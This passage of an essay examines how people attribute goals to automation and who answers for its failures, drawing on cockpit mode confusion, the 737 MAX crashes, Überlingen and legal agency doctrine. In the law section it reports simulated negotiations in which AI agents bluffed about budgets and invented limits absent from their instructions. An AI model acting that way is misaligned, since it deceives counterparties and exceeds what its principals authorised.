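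Because copies of a machine are alike, a machine's mistake can also spread further than a person's. A nurse who misreads a chart endangers the patients she sees that day, while a faulty update can reach every pump of a given model in one night.

People also vary over time in ways that software does not. A nurse is less alert at four in the morning than at ten, while the program performs the same at both hours. If the clinic has run out of the right cannulas, she may find a substitute that no procedure mentions, whether safe or unsafe, but the program cannot. An analyst who wrote down only the goal "restore treatment" for both the nurse and the program would have no reason to ask about sleep or supplies.

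The remedy also depends on what failed. The clinic can hire more staff, change the shifts or retrain the nurse, but she may forget the training or leave. A programmer can correct the software once and install the correction in every pump, but he may introduce another mistake into all of them. A technician has to replace a corroded contact in each pump separately. Saying that the nurse, the program and the pump all "failed to notice" the missing dose doesn't show which remedy is needed.

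### Pilots who lose track of the automation

Operators may have only seconds to decide which goals to attribute to a machine, while analysts have weeks. Airline pilots make this judgment throughout a flight. They enter a route and targets for speed and altitude into a flight management system, which then controls the aircraft in one of many modes. The mode determines the system's current goal and where its target comes from. It can change when a pilot presses a button, but also when the aircraft reaches a target or approaches an unsafe condition. For example, if a pilot has asked for a climb so steep that the airspeed leaves the permitted range, the system switches to a mode that protects the speed, and the rate of climb changes without further input from the pilot.

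Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation in the 1980s, said that the three most common questions in such cockpits were "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" The intentional stance is supposed to answer these questions. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, investigated why pilots had to ask them. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 percent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots with surprises to report may have been more likely to reply, so their accounts of those surprises are better evidence than the percentages.

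In one case, air traffic control had told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. They did so but left the old cruising altitude in the computer. At the point where the display showed the descent should begin, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. By the time the crew had worked out why, they were well above the planned path. When they started the descent, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the path, which set off an air traffic control alert.

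An intentional description suits this case well. The crew and the computer had the same goal, but the computer still "believed" the cruise altitude was 31,000 feet. Asking what the computer knew could have led a pilot to this discrepancy.

Sarter and Woods then tested 20 airline pilots on a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown highly automated aircraft for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. Few had any trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. Just before take-off, the pilots had to say how they would abandon it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle keeps pushing the engine levers towards take-off power, so a pilot who pulls them back must also disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step. Of the four who included it, one thought it was standard procedure and did not know what would happen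 if they skipped it.

A human co-pilot who saw the captain pull the levers back would understand that the take-off was over and let go. The autothrottle cannot detect that the captain has changed her mind, so treating it as a sensible colleague leads to a wrong prediction at a moment when there is little time to correct it. The pilots only described what they would do, and some might have felt the levers move and held them back, as two of them suggested. But Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not expect the movement would be ready for it.

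The test also examined how well pilots followed changes. Only one pilot could predict the whole sequence of mode indications during take-off. Later the experimenters cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Its pointer vanished from the display the pilots were watching, and some pilots took several minutes to notice. After the flight, pilots made remarks such as "I never knew that I did not know this."

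Other experiments also suggest that pilots are slow to revise the goal they have attributed to the automation. Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, asked 12 airline pilots to fly landing approaches in a mode that holds a chosen angle of descent. On one approach, an experimenter secretly selected a mode that holds a vertical speed instead, and the aircraft descended too fast. Ten of the 12 did not detect this before the aircraft was well below its intended path. A Flight Safety Foundation article (2008) cites Boeing research indicating that pilots miss 30 to 40 percent of mode changes on the main display, even though a green box briefly highlights each one.

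These pilots were mostly competent at attributing goals to the automation, but they lacked current information about which goal it had. Displays can supply some of that information, and Sarter and Woods recommended that the system show its states, transitions and goals more clearly. They also wanted training to explain how the modes work together, because pilots who could recite the facts about a mode sometimes couldn't apply them in flight. An operator who thinks in terms of goals therefore still needs some of the design stance, at least to know when the goals will change.

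### What people say about robots

The simulator could show a pilot that her prediction was wrong, whereas experiments on robots have usually tested whether people describe a robot's behaviour in mental terms. In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (2017), Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke gave 90 people pictures and descriptions of eight behaviours, performed by either a person or a humanoid robot. The participants judged how intentional each behaviour was and how plausible various explanations of it were. Their judgements of the person and the robot were largely similar, with some systematic differences in how plausible they found goals and dispositions as explanations.

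In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), Marchesi and colleagues showed participants photographs of the robot iCub in everyday scenes and asked them to move a slider towards either a mechanical or a mental explanation of what it was doing. Participants leaned towards the mechanical explanations overall but also chose a fair number of mental ones. The two results are compatible, because people may find it natural to say that a robot wants to clean the table and still prefer a mechanical explanation when given the choice.

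De Graaf and Malle found in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (2019) that people explaining behaviour in their own words used the same basic kinds of explanation for robots as for humans, including beliefs and desires, but in somewhat different proportions. Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke reviewed 155 empirical studies in *Mental State Attribution to Robots* (2022) and found that people generally attribute mental states more to other people than to robots, and more to robots than to computers. They also found conflicts between studies that relied on what people said and studies that measured their behaviour or brain activity.

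None of this shows whether attributing mental states to a machine helps people predict what it will do. A photograph of iCub can't test that, because it has no next action to predict. An engineer who refuses to say that a robot "wants" the cup may predict where its arm will go much better than someone who does say it. The research on pilots gives a reason to measure how people describe a machine separately from how well they predict it. Sarter and Woods found more gaps in pilots' understanding in the simulator than their surveys had led them to expect, and concluded that pilots, especially experienced ones, tended to overrate their own understanding. To find out whether mental descriptions help people with robots, researchers could teach one group a robot's goals and another its mechanism, then give the robot a faulty sensor and ask both groups what it will do next.

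### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months after onboard software acted on false sensor readings. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to pitch the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was already high. A wing stalls if this angle becomes too steep. Boeing made aerodynamic changes and added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). If either of two sensors reported a high angle while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

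The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed the crashes and Boeing's assessment of the MCAS software in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which draws on the preliminary accident reports. On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, the pilots brought it back up, and MCAS pushed again. After a pause while the flaps were out, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots did not fully counter the last few pushes, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 rose to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. That crash killed 157 people.

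"It believes the angle of attack is too high" would have explained to either crew why the nose kept going down, why the pushes resumed after each correction and why they would continue while the reading stayed high. It would also have suggested that correcting the nose would not stop the pushes, and that the pilots had to disconnect the motor that moved the stabiliser. Neither crew got this explanation. The captain's control column shook, and alerts showed that the left and right airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. None of the alerts that the NTSB lists named MCAS or the faulty sensor. The Ethiopian crew would also have heard a recorded voice warning "Don't sink", according to HeraldNet's *Safety board*.

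A different crew had met the same false reading on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. They noticed that something was automatically trimming the nose down, and the captain cut off the electric trim. He switched it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and cut it off again. This was a small experiment that could distinguish between explanations of the problem. The crew flew on safely with manual trim. According to the NTSB, the captain reported disagreeing speeds and altitudes and a pressure light to an engineer after landing, all of which were other effects of the failure. The NTSB does not list the automatic trimming among the problems he reported.

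The belief description also hides how easily MCAS could acquire a false belief. A rational pilot with two sensors 59 degrees apart would have doubted at least one of them, but MCAS acted on a high reading from either, and an engineer had to examine the design to discover this. The description doesn't explain why the sensor was wrong either, which requires the physical stance.

Operators can also easily mistake several alerts with one cause for separate problems, or for independent confirmation of the same problem. Here, the airspeed alert, the altitude alert and the shaking column all came from one false sensor reading that several systems used. Someone who reasoned upwards from the sensor, as Rasmussen describes, would have expected all three. The NTSB concluded that the crews had no tool to help them identify the most effective response.

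Boeing made a similar mistake about the pilots. In its safety assessment, it classified MCAS pushing the nose down when it shouldn't as a "major" hazard, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". In choosing this classification, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it without exceptional skill and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), allowed such assumptions. Boeing was in effect taking the intentional stance towards the pilots and predicting that they would act sensibly.

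But the sensible action depends on what a person knows. In Boeing's simulator, the test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier forces on the column and saw the nose drop. Boeing had moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating the bad sensor reading that could set MCAS off, so the test pilots did not face the shaking column and the disagreement alerts as well. Dana Schulze, the NTSB's director of aviation safety, called the combination "the actual scenario that never got evaluated in the simulator". Boeing had assumed that future crews would believe what the test pilots believed, even though the test pilots had far simpler evidence.

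The expected procedure also fitted MCAS poorly. Boeing concluded that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, but MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts of about ten seconds and stopped when the pilots used their switches. Rasmussen distinguishes following a familiar rule from reasoning about how a system works, and thinks people find it hard to switch between the two. He quotes an operator from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant who had interpreted a gauge using an emergency procedure written for the accidents its designers expected. Another operator said they were still trying to determine which procedure to use. The Lion Air crew who landed safely went through three checklists.

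The same program responded in the same way to the same kind of false reading on two aircraft thousands of kilometres apart, but the three crews all responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. When the NTSB announced its recommendations, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that in the two accidents "the crews did not react" as Boeing and the FAA had assumed.

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the effects of a bad sensor reading and instructed pilots to cut off the electric trim and leave it off. Boeing, meanwhile, was developing a change to the software. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutoff switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But MCAS had already moved the stabiliser, so they still had to pull on the column to keep the aircraft level. They would have faced that force even if they had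 correctly understood what the software was trying to do. The data suggest that the electric trim was on again about half a minute before impact, and that MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. One would require manufacturers that assume pilots will respond quickly and correctly to a failure to consider every alert that might accompany it. Others call for better methods of testing such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which action matters most. An assessor following these recommendations would start with the broken sensor and trace its effects through every system that uses its reading. The assessor would then put a crew in a simulator with the control column shaking and the airspeed readings disagreeing, and observe how they responded.

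## Treating people and machines together as one agent, and who answers for it

An assessor who puts a crew in a simulator with the control column shaking is testing the crew and the aircraft's software together. People already talk about such combinations as single agents. When they say that the hospital wants shorter waiting lists, or that the cockpit lost track of its altitude, they mean more than the hospital's director or the altimeter. An analyst who talks this way has to decide which people and things belong to the agent and where its goals come from. After an accident, somebody will also ask who answers for what the agent did.

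### Actors made of other actors

In i*, an actor can have other actors as its parts. Yu introduces these composite actors with the example of one person, the user of a wellness app. She tries to stay healthy in one Role and to become wealthy in another, and the app may address one Role and ignore the other. Each part is a full actor with its own goals and choices, and parts can depend on each other or on the whole. Parts can also be composite, so the same construction covers a person with two roles, a wearer with her insulin pump, and a clinic with its staff and computers.

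The analyst evaluates a composite as she would any i* model, by passing satisfaction values along the dependencies. But this method does not determine the composite's goal when its parts disagree. A clinic whose nurses want fewer night calls and whose patients want more has no goal about night calls until somebody decides on one. Processes don't raise this problem, because a process made of smaller processes does whatever they do in sequence. Yu acknowledges in a footnote that actors are harder to combine than processes or objects, because each part remains autonomous.

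Kroes, Franssen and colleagues (2004), in *Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems*, start from the intended function of the whole system and include anything that is necessary for that function and that somebody can design. A tyre on an aircraft's landing gear works without an operator, but the aircraft needs a pilot, and civil aviation also needs licences, insurers and laws. An analyst who left out the people and institutions would struggle to explain what makes a runway, a booking system and a luggage belt parts of one system.

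People have two roles in civil aviation. Pilots and air traffic controllers perform sub-functions, which engineers could in principle automate. Passengers use the system, which would have no function without users. Kroes and his co-authors remark that it would be absurd to replace the passengers with "auto-passengers". They therefore count people as elements of the system only when those people perform a sub-function. Someone who drives herself to work is both driver and user of the transport system, but she is part of it only as its driver.

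The wearer of an insulin pump is in the same position. She announces meals to the pump, a job that a sensor may do one day, but she is also the person the pump is meant to help, who wants to feel well enough to work. Modeling them as a composite actor called "wearer with pump" can hide the difference between these two roles. An analyst looking for parts to automate might then treat her wishes as another component to simplify.

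Kroes and colleagues add that people inside a large system also redesign it, so no designer controls the whole. They concede that their starting point becomes doubtful at this scale, because airlines, passengers and other interested parties have different ideas of what an airport is for, and usually none can impose theirs on the rest. They also reject part of Yu's vocabulary. In their view an artefact has a function, while goals belong to the people who use it. An analyst could translate most i* diagrams into these terms without changing any design decision, but doing so would remind her to ask whose goal each function serves.

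### A cockpit that remembers its speeds

A combination can have abilities that none of its members has alone. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* explains one such ability, drawing on more than 100 flights that Hutchins observed from the cockpit. In his example, the crew of an MD-80 airliner extend panels called slats and flaps in stages as the plane slows to land, because the wing would otherwise lose its lift. Each stage has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the plane's weight.

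About half an hour before landing, the pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight from a gauge and finds the matching card in a booklet. The card for 122,000 pounds gives 227 knots with everything retracted, 177 with the slats out, 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40. He puts the card where both pilots can see it, and they slide small markers called speed bugs to these four speeds on the rims of their airspeed dials. Later, when they are busier, they only need to see which marker the needle is approaching.

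The speed bugs let pilots see whether a needle is close to a marker instead of recalling a number and comparing it with the dial. Many people would call them a memory aid, but Hutchins disagrees because they do nothing to improve either pilot's memory. The cockpit remembers the speeds through the card, the markers, the pilots' knowledge of what each marker means, and their checks of each other's dials.

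This attribution is well supported because an observer can inspect most of the memory. She can read the card directly, though she has to infer what is in a pilot's head. If the pilot has chosen the wrong card, she can also see how the crew might discover the mistake, by comparing the weight shown on the card with the gauge a few inches away.

The cockpit also has an ability that nobody designed. An orange marker on the dial shows the target speed, and its base is about ten knots wide. A pilot can tell whether the aircraft is within five knots of the target by checking whether the needle points at any part of the base. An engineer who wrote the specification for a similar instrument told Hutchins that the specification did not state the width of the base. The drawings showed the base fitting between two large marks on the scale so that it would never hide more than one of them, which explains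 its width but not how pilots use it.

Remembering speeds is much less than having a goal. Hutchins studies how information moves through the cockpit, and *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow* applies the same view to flight deck design. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who developed the idea of a joint cognitive system, came closer to treating the person and machine together as an agent. In their 2005 book *Joint Cognitive Systems*, a system is cognitive if it can change its behaviour in the light of experience to achieve its ends, and these can be ends that a driver and car, or a crew and aircraft, have together. They study how well the combination stays in control and pay less attention to what passes between the person and the machine.

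Hollnagel and Woods set the boundary of a joint system according to the question being studied. They include things that matter for keeping control and that the system can itself control. Weather matters to a flight, but the crew can't control it, so it stays outside the boundary. An analyst studying a gust of wind might include only the pilot and the aircraft, while one studying a change of route would add the air traffic controller. This flexibility is useful in safety work, but it makes a joint system's goals depend partly on where the analyst sets the boundary.

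### When the whole has a view that its members lack

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give stricter conditions for treating a group as an agent. In *Group Agency* (2011), they define an agent as something that represents its surroundings, has motives, and acts on both. A simple machine can meet this definition, and their first example is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. A group has the added difficulty of forming one consistent view from its members' views.

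Suppose a chemical plant should shut down if a pressure reading is valid and the pressure exceeds the limit. An operator, a supervisor and an automatic monitor vote on whether each condition is met. The supervisor trusts the sensor but thinks a higher limit applies during this stage of production. The monitor has detected a fault in the sensor but calculates from other instruments that the pressure exceeds the limit.

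| Member | Reading valid? | Limit exceeded? | Shut down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supervisor | Yes | No | No |
| Automatic monitor | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for a shutdown and rejects the shutdown. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee that the group's answers will be complete and consistent if it has to work for every consistent set of individual views, count all members equally, and settle each question by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that question.

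The plant's engineers therefore have to give something up. If they let the members vote on the two conditions and then apply the rule, the plant shuts down, although only the operator thinks it should. Now suppose a shutdown also requires a third condition, that no test is under way, and each member denies a different one of the three. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the plant shuts down although none of its members thinks it should.

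In cases like this, List and Pettit have a good argument for attributing a view to the group itself. Someone who asked each member "Should we shut down?" would predict the wrong action. She would need to know the group's answers on the separate conditions and how it combines them to predict the right one. The group's view depends entirely on its members and the procedure, but it doesn't match any member's opinion.

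Whoever chooses the procedure also chooses which mistakes the plant will make. Suppose, for illustration, that each member answers each of the two original questions correctly nine times in ten, independently of the others. A majority of the three is then right about one question with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

When a shutdown is needed, voting on the conditions produces one with probability 0.972², or about 0.945. If the members vote directly on the shutdown, each supports it with probability 0.81, and a majority does so with probability

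0.81³ + 3 × 0.81² × 0.19 ≈ 0.905.

Voting on the conditions therefore misses 5.5 percent of the shutdowns the plant needs, and voting directly on the shutdown misses 9.5 percent. But when the reading is valid and the pressure is within the limit, voting on the conditions causes a needless shutdown 2.7 percent of the time, against 2.3 percent for the direct vote. An engineer who prefers the direct vote accepts many more missed shutdowns to avoid a few needless ones. The operator may not know that anyone made this choice, even though she will be at the controls when the plant fails to shut down.

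### Whether people and things belong on the same list

In the vote, the monitor counts as a member on the same terms as two people. The sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour defended this kind of equal treatment. In a 1986 study of a project to restore scallops to a bay in Brittany, Callon described the researchers, the fishermen and the scallops in the same vocabulary. The researchers had to win over the fishermen and get scallop larvae to attach to collectors. Later the larvae stopped attaching and the fishermen raided the protected stock, and Callon described both as betrayals.

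Latour's hotel key example makes the method easier to defend. A manager asks guests to leave their keys at the desk, but many forget. He then attaches a heavy weight to each key, and guests are glad to get rid of it. Someone who listed only the people and their intentions could not explain why more keys came back. Callon and Latour wanted researchers to look for whatever makes a difference to the outcome, without first assuming that only people act.

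Harry Collins and Steven Yearley attacked this approach in a 1992 essay, *Epistemological Chicken*. They argued that sociologists know something about how people form beliefs, but have to rely on marine biologists, or become amateur biologists themselves, to find out what scallops do. Describing scallops as actors therefore gives scientists back the authority that sociologists had been trying to examine. Collins and Yearley also thought the new vocabulary often added little. Latour had written that people delegate a porter's work to an automatic door-closer, but one could just as well say that a spring shuts the door. Callon and Latour replied that they did not attribute human intentions to things. They wanted a vocabulary that left the differences between people and things to be discovered.

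Engineers can answer the objection about expertise more easily than sociologists can, because they know how the monitor works or can ask someone who does. But the complaint about vocabulary applies fully to engineers too. Calling a door spring a porter probably won't help anyone design a better door, though calling the monitor a voter is useful if it leads someone to notice the conflict in the table.

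Kroes and colleagues also object to treating social and technical elements as similar nodes in a network. Physical laws and functional relations describe how hardware behaves, but researchers have no single accepted way to model people. Many sociologists describe people as having dispositions that circumstances trigger, while economists usually assume that people choose the option with the best expected outcome. People also follow rules, which they can misunderstand or decide to break. These differences are a reason to model people and machines differently once the analyst has identified them. They don't rule out listing both together at the start, because an analyst who lists only people may never notice that a machine is also giving orders.

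### Two orders over Lake Constance

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Their paths crossed at the same altitude near Überlingen, on the German shore of Lake Constance. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Both aircraft also carried TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which detects nearby aircraft and instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend.

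Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed what happened from the flight recorders, the radar and the radio. The times in the table come from its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
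| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his order to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller does not take it in |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. A copilot in the Tupolev, who had no official duties on the flight, had pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot questioned the descent again when the command changed to a faster climb, but the crew kept descending.

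The human controller and TCAS had the same goal of preventing a collision. The BFU concluded that the controller's order would still have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. If both crews had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. The danger came from one crew following the controller while the other followed TCAS. TCAS did not send its advice to the ground, so the controller could not know what it had advised, and TCAS did not take into account what he had said over the radio.

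The two controllers, like the members of the plant's voting group, needed a rule for combining their decisions, but the Tupolev's crew did not have a clear one. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The BFU found that the international regulations on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. It recommended that pilots follow TCAS even against a controller's order, unless doing so would be too dangerous, and that TCAS automatically send its advice to controllers.

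Listing the controller and TCAS side by side would help an analyst find the missing rule, but the analyst would have to treat them differently to explain why each acted as it did. TCAS calculated both pieces of advice from the aircraft's positions and movements. The controller was doing the work of several people. His colleague had gone to rest, which the company's management had tolerated for years on quiet nights, and the controller was moving between two workstations to handle a delayed Airbus as well.

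Technicians were also working on the radar system that night. Their work had disabled a visual warning that would have alerted the Zurich controller about two and a half minutes before the collision, and nobody had told him. The main telephone lines were off, and the backup had a fault. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger on his own system two minutes before the collision but could not get through by telephone. When the Zurich controller saw the Tupolev begin to descend, he thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus.

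### Blaming the nearest person

The BFU's report states that its purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. News organisations assigned blame anyway, though not all to the same parties. Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* mentioned only the individuals in its headline, but also reported that Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, was partly to blame. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* said that the report criticised Skyguide more widely than any other party, and that Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management. A few months earlier, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision had killed the controller. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others.

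Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, explains why blame tends to fall on the person at the controls. She argues that human operators of highly automated systems can absorb the moral and legal blame for failures they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish calls such an operator a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This can happen by accident or by design.

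Elish's main historical example is the Three Mile Island accident. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blockage accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The plant shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained out. Valves that should have let in more water had been left closed after a test two days earlier. The operators mistakenly concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

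Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident primarily to human error. Elish agrees that the operators' decisions made it much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, and they were misled because that tank remained full. The plant's managers had known about problems with the filter system for weeks and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. A journalist later said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone. That may be true, but it credits the automation for the designers' good decisions while holding the operators responsible for the consequences of the bad ones.

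The idea is a useful warning for readers of accident reports, but it does not determine how much blame an operator deserves. Elish applies it to people with "limited control", and control is a matter of degree. The Zurich controller could have prevented the danger with one instruction if he had noticed the conflict earlier, and the BFU thought regular monitoring of his radar screen should have revealed it. But he lacked a warning system, a telephone and a second controller, which only other people could have provided. Judging his share of the blame requires asking what each person knew and could have changed at the time.

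An analyst can sometimes spot a moral crumple zone before an accident. When Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly counter its MCAS software, it made them the last safeguard against a fault they had not been told how to recognise. If a safety analysis ends with "the operator will notice", someone should ask what the operator will be able to see and how long she will have to respond.

### Giving a machine responsibilities

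If operators get too much of the blame, one possible remedy is to give machines responsibilities of their own. In *Robots*, Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü propose that engineers give functional responsibilities to machines that learn and act with some independence, within a network that also includes designers, manufacturers, maintenance staff and users. A machine would have a task that matters morally, some ability to assess the results of its actions, and a way of correcting itself.

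Their model is the high-reliability organisation, a term for complex and dangerous enterprises, such as those in aviation or nuclear power, that run safely most of the time. When something goes wrong, such an organisation first asks what failed and how to stop it happening again. On this view, responsibility is mainly a way of regulating future behaviour. If reprogramming a robot makes the system safe, reprogramming is the right response, even though nobody can meaningfully punish a robot.

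This works well when responsibility means a task. A pump's software can be responsible for noticing an ineffective dose, just as a nurse can, and analysts using STPA already include such responsibilities in their control structures. But a nurse can also be answerable for the result. She can explain what she did, admit that she should have acted differently, apologise to the wearer, and lose her job. Software that detects and corrects its own error has done none of these things. As Johnson and Noorman argued, people who delegate work to an artefact hand over only the task.

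Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü accept much of this. They say a machine's responsibility can "by no means reduce the responsibility of engineers", and they cite with approval a draft rule that makes the people who design, develop or deploy a computing system morally responsible for its foreseeable effects. But then giving the machine a responsibility doesn't relieve the operator of blame. Doing so can help people find a missing safeguard, but they still have to decide who should have provided it.

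Their preference for learning over blame also leaves out compensation. They argue that so many people share the work in modern technical systems that it is generally impossible to blame one person. The victims' families at Überlingen could accept that and still ask who would pay them. An investigation that promises not to assign blame may get more honest answers from witnesses, but another institution then has to settle the claims.

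### What the law attributes, and to whom

Courts regularly decide who answers for actions that no single person intended. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), argue that courts can do the same for artificial intelligence without treating it as a person. They base their argument on how the law already uses the word "intent". In a well-known American case from 1954, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said that he had been joking. The court held him to it, whatever he had privately thought, because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious.

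A court can depart further from individual states of mind when judging a company, by adding together what several employees knew separately and holding that the company knew all of it. If one employee knows that a valve sticks and another knows that the plant relies on it, the company may count as knowing both, even though no employee has put the two facts together. This resembles the plant whose members vote on separate conditions and together reach a conclusion none of them holds. Courts accept this fiction because they want to hold powerful organisations accountable.

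Gervais and Nay separate questions of status, attribution and governance, which people tend to mix up. Status concerns whether something is a legal person with rights and duties. Attribution concerns whose intention or conduct an action counts as. Governance concerns practical arrangements such as regulation and insurance. A court can attribute a machine's conduct to a company without treating the machine as a legal person. American statutes already recognise contracts that "electronic agents" make without human review, and these contracts bind the business that deployed the agent.

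Gervais and Nay also apply the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, called principals. A principal who gives an agent a broad instruction, such as "get the best terms you can", generally bears the risk of how the agent carries it out. To see how this might work with machines, they simulated 100 negotiations between two AI agents over a software licence. The agents bluffed about budgets and costs, inventing limits that were not in their instructions. A principal is generally bound by misrepresentations that a human agent makes within the scope of their authority, and Gervais and Nay see no reason to exempt a company because its negotiator was a program.

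They think that whether to treat a machine's conduct as intentional should depend on the legal purpose. They would consider how independently the system acts, whether it keeps pursuing an objective despite obstacles, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how far anyone can explain its behaviour, and how dangerous the setting is. The same conduct might count as intentional in a claim for compensation but not in a criminal trial. They reject convicting a machine, since nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it. A prosecutor could instead ask whether the people who released it knew of a serious risk and ignored it.

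Gervais and Nay argue that treating a machine's actions as intentional does not make the machine a legal person in all but name, because the attribution holds only for a particular legal question, gives the machine no rights, and leaves a human or a company responsible. They compare machines with animals, which plainly pursue goals. The law makes the owners of dangerous dogs liable rather than holding the dogs guilty. Making a machine a legal person could weaken accountability by letting its makers blame the machine.

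This is a sensible way to stop people from avoiding responsibility by blaming a machine, but it is less helpful when the machine has several principals. A manufacturer built the Tupolev's TCAS equipment, an airline installed it and wrote the manual, and regulators published the rules about when to obey it. Gervais and Nay say that each party should be responsible for what it controls, whether the design, the setting, the safeguards or the decision to rely on the output. A court following this advice in the Überlingen case would still have had to decide how much each contribution mattered.

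The law can also deal with many machines without attributing goals to them. Suppose an injured wearer claims that her insulin pump was defective because its software counted insulin that never reached her. Under the American standard for defective design that Gervais and Nay cite, the court would ask whether a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk. Her lawyers would probably point to software that compares the glucose curve with the dose log as the alternative. Saying that the pump believed it had delivered the dose might help a jury follow the evidence, but her claim would not depend on it.

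Suppose two clinics use this pump, and both assign its software the goal "ineffective dose noticed" in their requirements models. In one clinic, the software misses a slipped cannula because the manufacturer made a programming mistake and never looked for it. In the other, the same mistake has the same result, but the manufacturer had sent out a correction three months earlier and the clinic had not installed it. The goal and the pump's failure are identical in both cases, but the manufacturer's staff have to explain the failure to the wearer in the first case, and the clinic's staff in the second.

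## AI systems whose goals nobody wrote down

When a programming mistake makes the pump's software miss a slipped cannula, the manufacturer can find the faulty line, and perhaps the person who wrote it. Trained software may have no such line. Suppose the manufacturer collects records of 200,000 doses that experienced nurses chose, with the glucose readings and meal for each, and uses machine learning to produce a program that chooses similar doses. Training adjusts many thousands of numbers inside the program until its doses come close to the nurses'. The engineers decide what data to use and when to stop training, but nobody writes rules for what dose to give with a meal.

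A year later, an engineer notices that the trained pump never gives more than nine units at once. The older pump had a limit of ten, which its designers chose to catch missed decimal points. She finds no such reason for the limit of nine. The records contained no larger dose because none of the nurses' patients had ever needed one. The limit looks like a safety feature and may protect some wearers, but a wearer who needs twelve units will get nine. If the manufacturer retrains the program on another hospital's records, the limit may disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

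### From requirements to examples

Rob Ashmore describes this change from a safety engineer's point of view in the University of York's *The importance of intent* (2019). In machine learning, he writes, the training data encode the function people want. This helps when people can collect examples of good behaviour but can't describe it precisely, as with a nurse's judgement about doses. In traditional safety work, engineers break each requirement down until they can write code for it, and they can trace the code back to the requirement.

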